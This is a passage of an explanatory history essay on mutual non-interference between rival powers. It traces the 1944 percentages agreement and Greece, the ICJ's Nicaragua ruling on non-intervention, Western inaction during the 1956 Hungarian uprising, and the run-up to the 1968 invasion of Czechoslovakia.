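# Mutual non-interference between rival powers and the people inside their spheres of influence

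## What do rivals give up when they agree to leave each other's spheres alone?

A sphere of influence is an area in which one outside power limits the choices of weaker states and excludes its rivals. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, traces the practice to a treaty of the sixth century BCE, under which Rome kept its ships away from Carthaginian waters and Carthage did not interfere with towns friendly to Rome. Two great powers that each hold a sphere often reach a written or unspoken agreement that neither will support people who oppose the other's rule. This mutual non-interference can lower the risk of war between them, but much of the harm it does falls on the people living inside the spheres, who have no part in making the agreement.

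### Moscow, October 1944

The "percentages agreement" between Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin is a small but complete example of such a deal. On 9 October 1944, with Soviet armies already in Romania and Bulgaria, Churchill passed Stalin a sheet of paper listing five countries. According to CVCE's *The division of Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin (1944)*, the Soviet Union was to have 90 per cent of the influence in Romania and 75 per cent in Bulgaria, Britain was to have 90 per cent in Greece, and the two would share Yugoslavia and Hungary equally. In Churchill's memoirs, excerpted by the International Churchill Society (2024), Stalin ticks the list with a blue pencil. Churchill then worries that they may seem cynical for disposing of matters "so fateful to millions of people" so casually, and he proposes burning the paper, but Stalin tells him to keep it. The Wilson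 Center's record of the conversation (1944) is drier, with Churchill naming Greece as a country of particular British interest and calling Romania "very much a Russian affair".

In December 1944 fighting broke out in Athens between ELAS, the communist-led partisan army that had resisted the German occupation, and British troops supporting George Papandreou's government. The fighting went on into January, and the Soviets sent ELAS no help. *Notes of G. Dimitrov on a Phone Call from Stalin* (Dimitrov, 1945) records that on 10 January Stalin said he had advised against starting the struggle and thought ELAS should have stayed in Papandreou's government. He said the Greeks had taken "a foolish step" and told Dimitrov, "We cannot send our troops to Greece." Stalin probably did not want to fight the British while both countries were still at war with Germany. Distance does not explain his refusal,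 since Soviet forces were then occupying Bulgaria, which borders Greece.

On the traditional account, which the International Churchill Society repeats, Stalin was honouring the October agreement. The historian John Newsinger goes further, writing that the deal allowed Churchill to suppress the Greek left "without any Russian criticism or interference". Roberts (1999) went through the Soviet archives for *Ideology, calculation, and improvisation* and came to think the agreement "more mythical than real". On his reading, the haggling over percentages was about who would run the Allied control commissions, which were to supervise Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary after their surrender. The Soviets expected to run the commissions in the countries they occupied, just as the British and Americans had occupied Italy and left them an advisory role there. The agreements that set up the commissions contain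 no percentages.

Greece does not fit that argument, and Roberts treats it separately. Soviet officials had begun to class Greece as part of the British sphere as early as 1943, and during the war they kept out of its affairs except to urge the partisans to compromise with their opponents. If so, the October 1944 paper did not cause Stalin's restraint that December, because the restraint predated it. The British had also proposed a more explicit swap in the summer of 1944, offering Moscow a free hand in Romania in return for one in Greece. The Soviets accepted a three-month trial, then backed away when Washington protested that it smacked of spheres of influence.

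There was still an exchange. Roberts also found that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, kept answering Western complaints about Eastern Europe by pointing to their own restraint in Greece, as if they expected the favour to be returned. Toye (2020) considers it debatable what Stalin really agreed to, but notes that the Soviet press reported genuine unanimity over all five countries. The evidence fits a tacit understanding better than a contract. In a tacit understanding, rivals follow a rule and expect each other to follow it without having stated it.

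The two sides gave up things of unequal value. The National Interest's *The Yalta Myth* points out that the percentages reflected military realities, with more than 300 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe. Churchill conceded a country he had little means of contesting. Stalin had an army next door to Greece, so his staying out probably made a larger difference to the people who had hoped for his help.

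### The parties to a sphere bargain

A sphere bargain is a written or tacit exchange in which each rival leaves the other's sphere alone. In Greece, Britain was the dominant power, the one that controls the sphere. The Soviet Union was the rival, the other great power, which could support people inside the sphere or abstain. The Greeks were the dependent population, the people who live inside a sphere under the dominant power or a government it sustains. ELAS was looking for an outside ally, a state, organisation or person beyond the sphere who helps people inside it resist or bargain with their rulers. In Romania, the Soviet Union was the dominant power and Britain was the rival.

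How much people in a sphere lose when the rival power stays out depends on what the dominant power wants from them. Defense Priorities places a sphere between colonial rule and leadership of an alliance. At a minimum, the dominant power keeps other great powers out, and it may also shape the foreign policy and the political and economic system of the states inside. Finland and Romania both ended up in the Soviet sphere after 1945. According to Roberts, Moscow chose not to occupy Finland or encourage its sovietisation, but it kept a firm grip on Romania. Finns therefore needed an outside ally much less than Romanians did.

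### Recognising a sphere, a border and a regime

Other powers may recognise a sphere formally, informally or not at all. Britain and Russia did so formally in 1907, when they signed a convention dividing Persia into a British and a Russian sphere. The secret protocol to the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 was also a formal recognition, and the only explicit agreement on spheres that Roberts finds in Soviet wartime diplomacy. He says it defined such a deal for Moscow as "exclusive freedom of political and diplomatic manoeuvre" in the area concerned. The United States never obtained a treaty for its sphere in the Western Hemisphere during the nineteenth century, but other powers came to recognise it informally. Other great powers largely refuse to recognise Russia's present claim to a sphere that includes Ukraine.

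Informal recognition is the hardest kind to identify. *Beyond the Pejorative* (Hast, 2012) borrows the theorist Hedley Bull's distinction between the fact of a sphere and a right to it. When President Monroe warned European states in 1823 to stay out of the Americas, they took the warning into account as American policy without conceding that the United States was entitled to exclude them. For the Cold War, Hast relies on Paul Keal, who inferred tacit understandings from cases where one superpower intervened in its own sphere and the other conspicuously failed to respond. Edy Kaufman, another scholar of the period, observed that the rival condemned such interventions only in words. Inaction alone is weak evidence of an understanding, however, because a government that cannot act will also do nothing. Bull also doubted that either superpower ever gave the other a free hand. Each kept an interest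 in the other's sphere, and the understandings shifted through competition and struggle.

A government can also accept part of what a dominant power asks and refuse the rest. In the 1940s, questions about borders, regimes and opponents arose separately, and Western governments answered each differently.

In December 1941 Stalin asked the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, to recognise the Soviet frontiers of June 1941, which included the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Eden refused, and the Anglo-Soviet treaty of 1942 left frontiers out. Stalin cabled Molotov that the omission was perhaps not a bad thing, since it "gives us a free hand" and force would decide the frontiers anyway.

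The Western governments set conditions for accepting regimes in Eastern Europe. The US State Department's *Sixth plenary meeting, February 9, 1945, 4 p.m., Livadia Palace* (1945) lists an American draft of a Declaration on Liberated Europe among the Yalta conference papers. In the final version, the three powers undertook to help liberated nations hold free elections. Roosevelt wrote in a letter included in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* that any interim government in Poland had to pledge free elections "at the earliest possible date". On paper, the West did not sign Eastern Europe away at Yalta, though it is often remembered as having done so. Its diplomats went on citing the declaration. In March 1945 Harriman (1945), the American ambassador in Moscow, pressed Molotov to settle a political crisis in Romania in line with it. At the Potsdam conference that summer, the US State Department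 recorded President Truman as saying that the United States would recognise Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria only once it had free access to them.

Governments that still refused to recognise those regimes gave the regimes' opponents little effective help. On 8 March 1945, in a telegram now at the Churchill Archives Centre (1945), Churchill proposed asking Stalin to make sure that Romania's new government did not purge the opposition. The help he proposed was therefore an appeal to the power that controlled the country. By 3 April, in *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*, he was complaining that the Russians were "firmly excluding both you and us from any say" in Romanian affairs. Stalin thus came close to getting what mattered most to him, the absence of effective foreign support for his opponents.

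In a paper the US State Department published, American officials preparing for Potsdam noted that Moscow was strengthening its control over Eastern Europe through bilateral alliances and by acting alone in Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary. By the end of 1949, communist parties governed all three countries, Germany had split into two states, and the United States had joined most of Western Europe in NATO. The two camps had no treaty setting out the terms, but each mostly left the core of the other's sphere alone.

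### The ladder of outside help

Non-interference means not supporting a foreign government's domestic opponents, whether with force, money, publicity or diplomacy. These kinds of support can be ranked roughly by their cost and danger to the opponents' foreign ally, and international judges have ruled on several of them. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, for supporting the contras, armed groups fighting to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

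| Rung | What an outside ally does | How the Court treated it in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Condemns the rulers, takes up prisoners' cases, withholds recognition | Not at issue |
| Broadcasting and information | Sends in news, books and radio programmes | Ruled only on a guerrilla manual that encouraged breaches of humanitarian law |
| Asylum | Takes in people who flee | Not at issue |
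| Money and equipment | Funds, supplies or trains opponents | Unlawful intervention; arming and training are also a use of force |
| Sanctions | Cuts trade or aid | No breach of the customary rule |
| Covert action | Carries out secret attacks or sabotage | Unlawful use of force, in the case of mined ports and raids on oil installations |
| Armed force | Sends troops | Unlawful, with an exception for self-defence against an armed attack |

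Rivals can rule out some forms of interference and tolerate others. If Newsinger is right that the Soviets did not even criticise British conduct in Athens, Moscow did not interfere at all there in December 1944. London and Washington went no further than criticism over Romania. Two agreements called non-interference can therefore leave a dependent population in very different positions. It also matters who makes the promise, because a government that gives up its own support for foreign dissidents has not necessarily agreed to stop support from churches, trade unions or private broadcasters.

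### The legal rule of non-intervention

International law has its own non-intervention rule, which is easy to confuse with a sphere bargain. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, and Article 2(7) keeps the UN itself out of matters that are essentially domestic. Neither article specifies what one state may do to another by means short of force. The International Court of Justice found the non-intervention rule in custom, meaning settled practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. It relied partly on declarations the United States had accepted, including the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

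In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to interfere in matters another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. The Court found, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken this customary rule by training, arming, financing and supplying the contras. Funding alone counted as intervention, but not as a use of force. The Court found that the United States did not break the rule by ending economic aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent or imposing a trade embargo, although the embargo violated a 1956 treaty between the two countries. Humanitarian aid was lawful if it went to everyone in need, not only to the contras and their dependents.

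Under the coercion test, a grant to an armed opposition is unlawful but an embargo that hurts the whole population is not, so legality does not follow the order of the ladder. Criticism and asylum would ordinarily seem to be lawful too, though the Court did not have to rule on them.

The judges also found that states had not acquired a general right to support an opposition whose cause seemed especially worthy. Governments that had intervened for such reasons had defended themselves on political grounds, without claiming that the law allowed it.

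This rule protects the weak state from everyone, including the dominant power, whereas a sphere bargain protects the dominant power from its rival. Applied to Romania in 1945, the rule as the Court stated it would have forbidden the West to arm the opposition and the Soviet Union to coerce Romanians in their choice of government, but the understanding between the great powers restrained only the West.

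A bargain between rivals also differs from international law in that interference by one rival releases the other. The United States argued that Nicaragua was itself arming rebels in El Salvador. The International Court of Justice answered that, even if this were true, only the victims of such acts could take proportionate counter-measures, and a third state could not intervene in response. In *Spheres of Influence and International Law*, Keal judges the legal status of spheres uncertain and notes that both superpowers justified their interventions chiefly by their security needs.

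The law can favour the dominant power in one respect. A government may invite foreign help but an opposition may not, because, as the Court reasoned, little would remain of the rule against intervention if any opposition group could waive it. This reasoning is sound where the government is in some sense the country's own. But where the dominant power installed the government, the same principle lets that government call in its patron's troops, while its opponents cannot lawfully call in anyone. Moscow claimed such an invitation when it sent its army into Budapest in 1956.

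## Why did the West not help Hungary in 1956?

On 23 October 1956 a demonstration in Budapest for free elections and the withdrawal of Soviet troops turned into an armed uprising. Twelve days later the Soviet army attacked in force and crushed it. The United States and its allies condemned the invasion and took in refugees, but they sent the rebels no troops or weapons. American leaders had been promising for four years to work for the "liberation" of Eastern Europe, but their officials had never found a way to keep that promise. Soviet leaders invaded mainly because communist rule in Hungary was collapsing. The United States had tried to make it easier for them to let Hungary go by saying it did not see the country as a future military ally, but this did not change their minds.

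### "Liberation" in public and in secret

In the 1952 presidential campaign, Dwight Eisenhower and his future secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, attacked the Democrats for merely containing Soviet power. They called for the liberation of countries that Moscow already controlled, a goal also called "rollback". According to the Hungarian historian Csaba Békés, in *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution* (2002), the promise helped the Republicans win, and early in 1953 it became official policy. Eisenhower intended only peaceful liberation, through words and, at most, political pressure.

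The secret policy papers were much less ambitious. In December 1953 the National Security Council, where the president and senior cabinet members settled foreign and defence policy, adopted NSC 174. It contained no concrete plan for freeing the "satellites", as American officials called the Eastern European states under Soviet control. It concluded that only war or Soviet consent could detach a major satellite from the bloc.

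A new paper, NSC 5608, replaced it in July 1956. In the draft, the staff of the National Security Council (1956) wrote that Soviet domination "remains firm" and that they knew of no underground group capable of coordinated, sustained resistance. They also thought that Khrushchev's attack on Stalin's reputation had unsettled the satellite parties and given the United States somewhat more influence. But they doubted that any satellite could copy Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow in 1948. According to Békés, the resulting policy was to support, as a first step towards freedom, "national communist" governments that would keep the communist system but gain some independence from Moscow.

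The National Security Council's *US Policy toward the Soviet Satellites in Eastern Europe* (1956) also recognised that people in the satellites were losing hope and becoming readier to accommodate their rulers, because the West could neither get the satellites onto the agenda of talks with Moscow nor offer much prospect of an early end to Soviet control. An annex gave the American-funded radio stations the task of countering this by keeping up faith in "the eventual restoration of freedom" while "avoiding any incitement to premature revolt". A listener in Budapest could easily take hope from the broadcasts without noticing that they stopped short of encouraging an uprising.

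According to the National Security Council's record of its meeting on 12 July, ministers refused even to ask Congress for more freedom to send surplus food to the Soviet satellites. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, thought Congress would never agree. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, feared that American food would make the regimes more stable by raising living standards. Eisenhower approved an amended version of the policy paper on 18 July. The United States then had a policy for slow change inside communist systems but no plan for what to do if a revolution broke out.

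### The uprising begins

The Hungarian revolt followed a crisis in Poland. Soviet leaders had considered using force there but settled with the new party leader, Władysław Gomułka, after he assured them that his reforms would not endanger communist rule or the unity of the bloc. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, later told the American ambassador that Soviet forces could have crushed the Poles "like flies".

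The Hungarian party leader, Ernő Gerő, asked for Soviet troops on the evening of 23 October. Békés, in *Sixty Years On* (2016), finds that the Presidium, the Soviet party's ruling committee, was reluctant to send them and agreed only after repeated appeals and pressure from the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov. One member, Anastas Mikoyan, wanted to rely on Imre Nagy, a reformist communist and former prime minister. "Let the Hungarians restore order for themselves," Mikoyan argued, but his colleagues overruled him.

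Soviet troops moved into Budapest on 24 October, with orders to shoot only if attacked. Békés considers this the worst decision the Presidium could have made. The limited show of force enraged the population without frightening it, and scattered clashes grew into a war against the Soviet army. Nagy became prime minister that day, but each concession he and Moscow made persuaded more Hungarians that they could win all their demands.

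The uprising took Washington by surprise. On 25 October Dulles suggested a letter to the UN Security Council. Eisenhower was in no hurry and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1956), did not think the United States "should walk in this alone". Britain and France joined the American request, and the Council took up Hungary on 28 October.

Eisenhower was also worried about war. On 26 October he asked the National Security Council whether Soviet leaders might take extreme measures, or even start a global war, if they feared losing the satellites. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, proposed telling Moscow that the United States would accept neutral status for the satellites like that of Austria, which had declared itself permanently neutral the year before, after the occupying powers left. That afternoon Dulles (1956), in *Memorandum of a Conversation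 Between the Secretary of State and the Director*, objected that the Russians could publicise a private approach and so convince the rebels that Washington was working with Moscow behind their backs. He also doubted that the United States should seem to commit these countries to neutrality.

### The Dallas assurance

Dulles used part of Stassen's idea the next day in a speech in Dallas. He praised the "heroic people of Hungary" and offered economic help to the satellites as they became independent, whatever form of society they chose. Then he tried to reassure Moscow: "We do not look upon these nations as potential military allies." Eisenhower had approved the speech the day before, according to a note to the State Department's *Address by the Secretary of State Before the Dallas Council* (1956). Békés found that Dulles had also planned to say that the United States would accept neutrality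 for these countries and that they would never join NATO, but both points were removed at the last moment.

Even in its shortened form, the statement was a change of policy. Békés points out that the administration had assumed that any satellite that became independent would join the West, including NATO. Dulles was now telling Moscow that it could let Hungary go without gaining a new enemy on its border. But his words also implied that the United States would not fight for Hungary, and Békés thinks that is how Soviet leaders understood them.

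On the morning of 29 October Dulles telephoned Eisenhower and proposed that Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, bring the statement to the Soviet government's attention "at as high a level as possible". Eisenhower agreed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Secretary* (1956), he then said the Soviets might be readier to "talk sense" than at any time since he took office, and suggested a meeting. Dulles agreed that it was time to talk about reducing tensions, but warned against anything that would look to the satellites "as though we were selling them out". Eisenhower accepted this and said nothing could be done until the present crisis had settled down.

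Bohlen wrote in his memoirs that he delivered the message and that it carried no weight. His telegrams about his talks with Zhukov do not mention it. The first, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, covers a reception on 29 October at which Zhukov defended the intervention. He told Bohlen that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, existed to protect socialist governments from any threat. Bohlen replied that he knew of nothing in its text to justify intervention inside a member state, and Zhukov answered that the pact "envisaged" it. If Zhukov meant this, a promise about military alliances addressed only part of Moscow's concern, because Soviet leaders also wanted Hungary to stay communist.

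### Why the Presidium changed its mind

The best evidence for what happened next is the notes that V. N. Malin, a senior party official, took at the Presidium's meetings. The Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises* describes them as the only known contemporary record of the sessions at which Soviet leaders wavered between withdrawal and invasion. The notes are fragmentary, and historians disagree about them.

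On 30 October, as a visiting Chinese delegation urged restraint, the Presidium unanimously agreed to withdraw Soviet troops from Hungary if Nagy's government asked. At a Kremlin reception that evening, Zhukov told Bohlen that the army already had orders to leave Budapest. Bohlen (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called the statement "absolutely without qualification", but noticed that the Soviet leaders looked glummer than the day before. On 31 October the Presidium decided instead to crush the revolution.

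Some historians take the first decision as a sign that Moscow was briefly ready to give Hungary up, but Békés argues that the offer depended on two conditions: Nagy had to restore order under a communist system and keep Hungary in the Soviet bloc. When the foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, supported withdrawal, he said that Moscow would face a long struggle with "national-Communism", so he expected Hungary to remain communist. On 1 November Mikoyan was still asking his colleagues to wait ten to fifteen days before invading, but he told them at the same meeting that they could not let Hungary leave "our camp". Mikoyan was the most conciliatory member of the Presidium, so the others were very unlikely to accept a democratic and neutral Hungary.

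By 30 October Nagy could no longer meet those conditions. He announced the return of multi-party government that day, and a crowd stormed the Budapest party headquarters and killed some of its defenders. Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, cabled Moscow that the Hungarian government was moving "irreversibly in a reactionary direction". The Presidium replied on 31 October that it agreed. Nagy declared Hungary neutral and withdrew it from the Warsaw Pact only on 1 November, after the Presidium had decided to invade, so these steps cannot have caused the decision, though they may have hardened it.

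Soviet leaders were also afraid that the revolt would spread. Students in Romania had begun to protest, and Togliatti reported fears in his own party that events in Poland and Hungary could split the Soviet leadership.

The Suez crisis came to a head in the same days. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October in secret agreement with Britain and France, which issued an ultimatum the next day and began bombing on 31 October. Egypt had been moving closer to Moscow. According to Malin's notes, Khrushchev argued on 31 October that the Americans, British and French would see a retreat from Hungary as weakness and would gain Hungary as well as Egypt. The United States opposed the attack, but Molotov had told Bohlen on the evening of 30 October that Washington was in "cahoots" with its allies. Suez probably made withdrawal look more humiliating and may have hastened the reversal. Békés is fairly certain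 that the Soviets would have followed a similar policy without it, and Nagy's inability to meet the Presidium's conditions supports this view.

The Dallas assurance could have encouraged either withdrawal, by easing Soviet fears about NATO, or invasion, by easing fears of an American response. Dulles gave it publicly three days before the Presidium agreed to withdraw and four days before it decided to invade, so the assurance cannot explain why the Presidium changed its mind. Bohlen's private message may have arrived between the two decisions, but it repeated what Dulles had already said. At most, the assurance made Soviet leaders more confident that they could invade without risking a war with the United States.

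Tito's behaviour is further evidence that events inside Hungary were decisive. He had more to gain than anyone from a communist government in Budapest that was independent of Moscow. Yet on the night of 2 November he agreed to a second Soviet intervention, because he too thought that communism in Hungary was about to fall. Afterwards he called the first intervention a mistake but the second unavoidable. Soviet forces attacked Budapest at dawn on 4 November and installed a new government under János Kádár.

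### The options in Washington

Hungary had no border with a NATO country, so Western troops would have had to cross neutral Austria or fly over communist states to intervene. They would then have faced a much larger Soviet force close to its own bases, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Békés calls non-intervention the only rational decision, because fighting in Hungary could have started a third world war. Few historians disagree with him about the use of force, but that does not settle whether it is right to abandon people for the sake of peace.

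The United Nations offered a safer way to act, but the Soviet Union could veto any resolution in the Security Council. In Békés's view, Washington took Hungary to the Council partly to hide that it had no means of helping, and was content to leave the matter there until 4 November. On the morning of the invasion, the only item on the agenda of the Council's *754th Meeting* (1956) was still the letter that the three Western governments had sent on 27 October. After the Soviet delegate vetoed an American resolution, the question went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but which cannot compel a state to obey. In December, Time reported, the Assembly called on Moscow to make "immediate arrangements" to withdraw under UN supervision, but Moscow ignored the call.

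Negotiated neutrality was the most promising option, but American leaders never tried it. Dulles had good reason to fear that secret talks would demoralise the rebels. But because of his caution, the United States gave only a vague public assurance and made no proposal to which Moscow could respond. On 29 October Eisenhower thought the Soviets were unusually ready to talk, but he still decided to wait. The next day the Presidium discussed withdrawing troops. Washington never found out what Moscow would have accepted. An American offer might not have changed the result, because Soviet leaders wanted Hungary to remain communist, whereas neutral Austria had never been communist.

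Covert help would have needed people inside Hungary to receive it. NSC 5608 had found no organised underground in any satellite, and the groups that formed in October were new and scattered. Even Zhukov did not accuse the United States of arming them. According to the State Department, he told Bohlen that the insurgents had captured many American rifles, but thought these were probably leftovers from the Second World War, smuggled in from Austria.

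The Suez crisis made it harder for the West to respond, because the United States was trying to stop its two main allies from fighting in Egypt while asking them to support it over Hungary. But Dulles gave his speech in Dallas two days before Israel attacked Egypt, so the United States had decided to reassure Moscow rather than threaten it before the alliance split. Békés calls Suez "a handy excuse" and adds that the West was just as passive in 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and no such quarrel divided the allies.

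### What Hungarians heard on the radio

Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to the Soviet satellite states from Munich, presented itself as a private station, but the CIA financed it, and the Wilson Center lists guidance that the agency prepared for its broadcasts on 25 October. During much of the uprising, its Hungarian service attacked Nagy as a communist with Soviet blood on his hands. American policy since July had been to encourage national communists as a first step towards independence, so the station was undermining the kind of leader that the United States meant to encourage.

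After the invasion, many people blamed the station for the deaths. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, telephoned Eisenhower on 9 November to say delegates felt that the United States had been "exciting the Hungarians" for ten years and had now turned its back on them. Eisenhower insisted that "we have never excited anybody to rebel," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversations With the President* (1956).

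Radio Free Europe's broadcasts to Hungary did not always follow its written policy. In December 1956 William Griffith, the station's political adviser, reviewed the Hungarian scripts for his superiors. He found relatively few outright breaches of policy and no general call to revolt. But some programmes had given the insurgents tactical advice on fighting the Soviet army, and others had implied that foreign help would come if they kept fighting. On 4 November, with Soviet tanks already in Budapest, an announcer read out a British newspaper's prediction that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians could hold out for three or four days.

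Many Hungarians expected help. Békés cites a February 1957 survey of 1,000 refugees in Austria, in which 96 per cent said they had expected some kind of American support. Of these, 77 per cent, or almost three-quarters of the whole sample, had expected military support. However, refugees were not typical of the population, and the interviewers questioned them after the defeat. The survey also does not show how many had formed their hopes by listening to the radio. Békés thinks that the revolt broke out for internal reasons and because of Soviet mistakes, and that American propaganda helped turn it into an armed one.

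### The dead, the refugees and the trials

By commonly cited estimates, about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died. Around 200,000 people fled the country, most of them across the Austrian border. In December, when Vice President Richard Nixon went to Vienna to look into the refugees' needs, Time reported that some 130,000 had reached Austria. Within 48 hours of his visit to the UN, the White House added $4 million to the $1 million it had already given for their relief. The only outside help Hungarians received on a large scale was asylum for those who left.

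Kádár's government imprisoned thousands of those who stayed and executed more than 200 for their part in the uprising. Nagy had taken refuge in the Yugoslav embassy, and Soviet forces seized him when he came out under a promise of safe conduct. On 16 June 1958 Radio Moscow announced the executions of Nagy, his defence minister Pál Maléter, and others. The State Department condemned the executions the next day.

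### Did the West miss a chance?

Békés thinks the division of Europe in 1945 settled Hungary's fate in advance. He says both superpowers treated the division as a tacit agreement, recorded in no official document, and relied on it whenever a crisis broke out in the other's half of Europe. American talk of liberation hid this from the public and from Eastern Europeans. He thinks Western governments were moving towards open acceptance of the division well before the uprising. In May 1953 Churchill told the House of Commons that he recognised the Soviet Union's right to a security zone in Eastern Europe. His successor, Anthony Eden, took a plan to the 1955 Geneva summit that would have reunified Germany and, in effect, confirmed the existing order elsewhere on the continent, but the Americans and West Germans blocked it.

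Other historians think events could more easily have gone differently. Mark Kramer, who translated Malin's notes into English, takes the decision of 30 October as evidence that the Presidium was more flexible than previously assumed. Vladislav Zubok has argued that a less violent leader than Khrushchev would not have sent Soviet tanks into Budapest. Charles Gati, a political scientist who left Hungary as a refugee in 1956, faults Washington for making no serious diplomatic effort. According to Békés, Gati argues that the United States should have offered to withdraw its troops from a Western European country if the Soviets withdrew theirs from Hungary.

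Békés argues that the presence of Soviet troops did not decide whether a country stayed communist. Bulgaria had none after 1947, Czechoslovakia had none between 1945 and 1968, and Romania had none after 1958, yet communist rule survived in all three. The Soviet Presidium had also approved withdrawing troops from Hungary without any Western concession. He suggests that Moscow would have given up Hungary itself only if the West had handed over something of equal value, such as Greece, Denmark or the Netherlands. He offers this absurd exchange to show that no acceptable deal existed.

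This is a strong argument against the idea that diplomacy could have won Hungary a Western-style democracy, but a weaker one against the more modest hope of a reformed communist government with no Soviet troops in the country. Békés himself believes that Moscow was ready to offer this on 30 October, which was more than it had offered Poland or would offer any satellite in the following decades. To get it, Hungarians would have had to stop well short of free elections. By the end of October most of them would probably no longer have accepted that, but neither the American government nor its radio station encouraged them to consider it.

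Békés argues that the United States missed its opportunity earlier, in June 1956, after Polish forces put down a workers' revolt in Poznań with great bloodshed. He thinks Washington should then have told Eastern Europeans plainly that no help would come, and encouraged them to press for a more liberal form of communism. This message would have been hard to send and would have pleased Moscow, but it would have given people a truer idea of their chances before they decided whether to take up arms.

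His claim of a tacit agreement needs some qualification. NSC 5608's list of obstacles to Soviet control still included the West's refusal to accept the satellite regimes as permanent. So in July 1956 the American government was resigned to the Soviet sphere but had not agreed to it, and its inaction that autumn could have come from weakness as easily as from an agreement.

The uprising made the two sides' expectations clearer. Western governments protested at the UN, but by the spring of 1957 they were talking to Moscow again, and preparations for a new summit began later that year. Békés concludes that Soviet leaders gained a "firm guarantee" that they could put down future revolts inside their bloc without having to consider the West's view.

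## Did the West consent to the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968?

On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet army, with units from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria, invaded Czechoslovakia, a communist ally whose leaders had ended press censorship and begun to loosen party control. Six days later Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, told the Czechoslovak leaders in Moscow that President Lyndon Johnson had in effect accepted the invasion in advance. No known American document supports this claim. But American officials had spent the summer telling Moscow that they were carefully staying out of the affair, and within a month of the invasion they were trying to revive plans for a summit meeting that it had prevented. Soviet leaders had so little to fear from the American reaction that they hardly needed consent.

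### The Prague Spring

Alexander Dubček took over the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968. In April the party adopted an Action Programme that promised freer speech and curbs on the secret police while keeping the communists in power. Newspapers soon went well beyond it. Dubček knew what had happened to Imre Nagy, and he kept assuring Moscow that Czechoslovakia would stay in the Warsaw Pact.

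Soviet leaders doubted that the West consented. *Ideology and the Cold War* (Kramer, 1999) concludes from the records of the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, that they worried about the alliance as much as about communist doctrine. In May the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that Czechoslovakia was becoming "a second Romania", which would be enough to bring down the Warsaw Pact. Romania had stayed in the pact but ran its own foreign policy. In July five Warsaw Pact parties sent Prague a letter, published as TASS's *The Warsaw Letter* (1968), warning that reactionaries with imperialist backing were threatening socialism there.

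Two meetings around the beginning of August, at the border village of Čierna nad Tisou and then in Bratislava, seemed to end the crisis. *Time* reported a victory for the Czechoslovaks. The American embassy in Prague credited Dubček with "staring down the Soviet threat of force". But its *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968) pointed out that the joint declaration he had signed obliged every signatory to defend "socialist achievements", which could later be used to justify an intervention.

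### A deliberate distance

That summer, Johnson wanted Moscow to hold talks on limiting nuclear missiles and to help get North Vietnam to negotiate an end to the Vietnam War. According to *West European Security in the Aftermath of the 1968 Soviet Invasion* (Fojtek, 2003), Johnson's officials feared that showing marked support for the Czechoslovak reformers might provoke the Soviets. The West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, was just as anxious to avoid provoking them.

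This caution was defensible, because the Soviet press was already accusing the CIA and the Pentagon of plotting in Prague, and open American help would have made the charge look true. On 10 August, at Johnson's ranch in Texas, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, "Don't give the Russians a pretext for action." Nixon agreed that public comment would not help.

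Rusk had called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 22 July to deny the accusations. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, this was the first time anyone had spoken to Dobrynin officially about Czechoslovakia. Rusk said that the Soviet embassy knew better than anyone how much restraint the United States had shown. He wondered aloud whether the charges were meant to prepare the ground for action against Czechoslovakia. If so, he said, his government would "deeply regret it". The one consequence he mentioned was the effect on relations, which he said could only be "very negative".

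A few days later Nixon asked whether Washington could put Czechoslovakia "on the scales" in its dealings over Vietnam. *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Czechoslovakia in 1968* (Fojtek, 2008) reports that Rusk saw little room for that. Washington therefore does not seem to have kept its distance as part of a trade. American officials had other priorities and thought they could do the reformers more harm than good.

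American officials also made sure Moscow noticed their restraint. On 19 August, the day before the invasion, Dobrynin took Under Secretary of State Eugene Rostow aside at a dinner on the yacht *Honey Fitz*. Rostow told him that the United States had tried not to make the Soviet problem "more complex", and Dobrynin said his government appreciated it.

Fojtek lists several historians, including Jiří Valenta and Karen Dawisha, who think the hands-off policy encouraged the Soviets to invade. It could have done so because American officials, in trying to deny Moscow a pretext, also removed any doubt about how they would respond. This was not consent to an invasion, but it would have helped a government planning one.

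### The evening of 20 August

Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, asked for an urgent appointment and met Johnson at the White House at 8.15 that evening. Walt Rostow, Eugene's brother and the president's national security adviser, sat in. After some small talk, Dobrynin read out a message that the Czechoslovak government had asked its allies for military help against a conspiracy of internal and external forces, and that Soviet troops had orders to enter the country. According to the message, none of this affected American state interests, and it "should not harm the Soviet-American relations".

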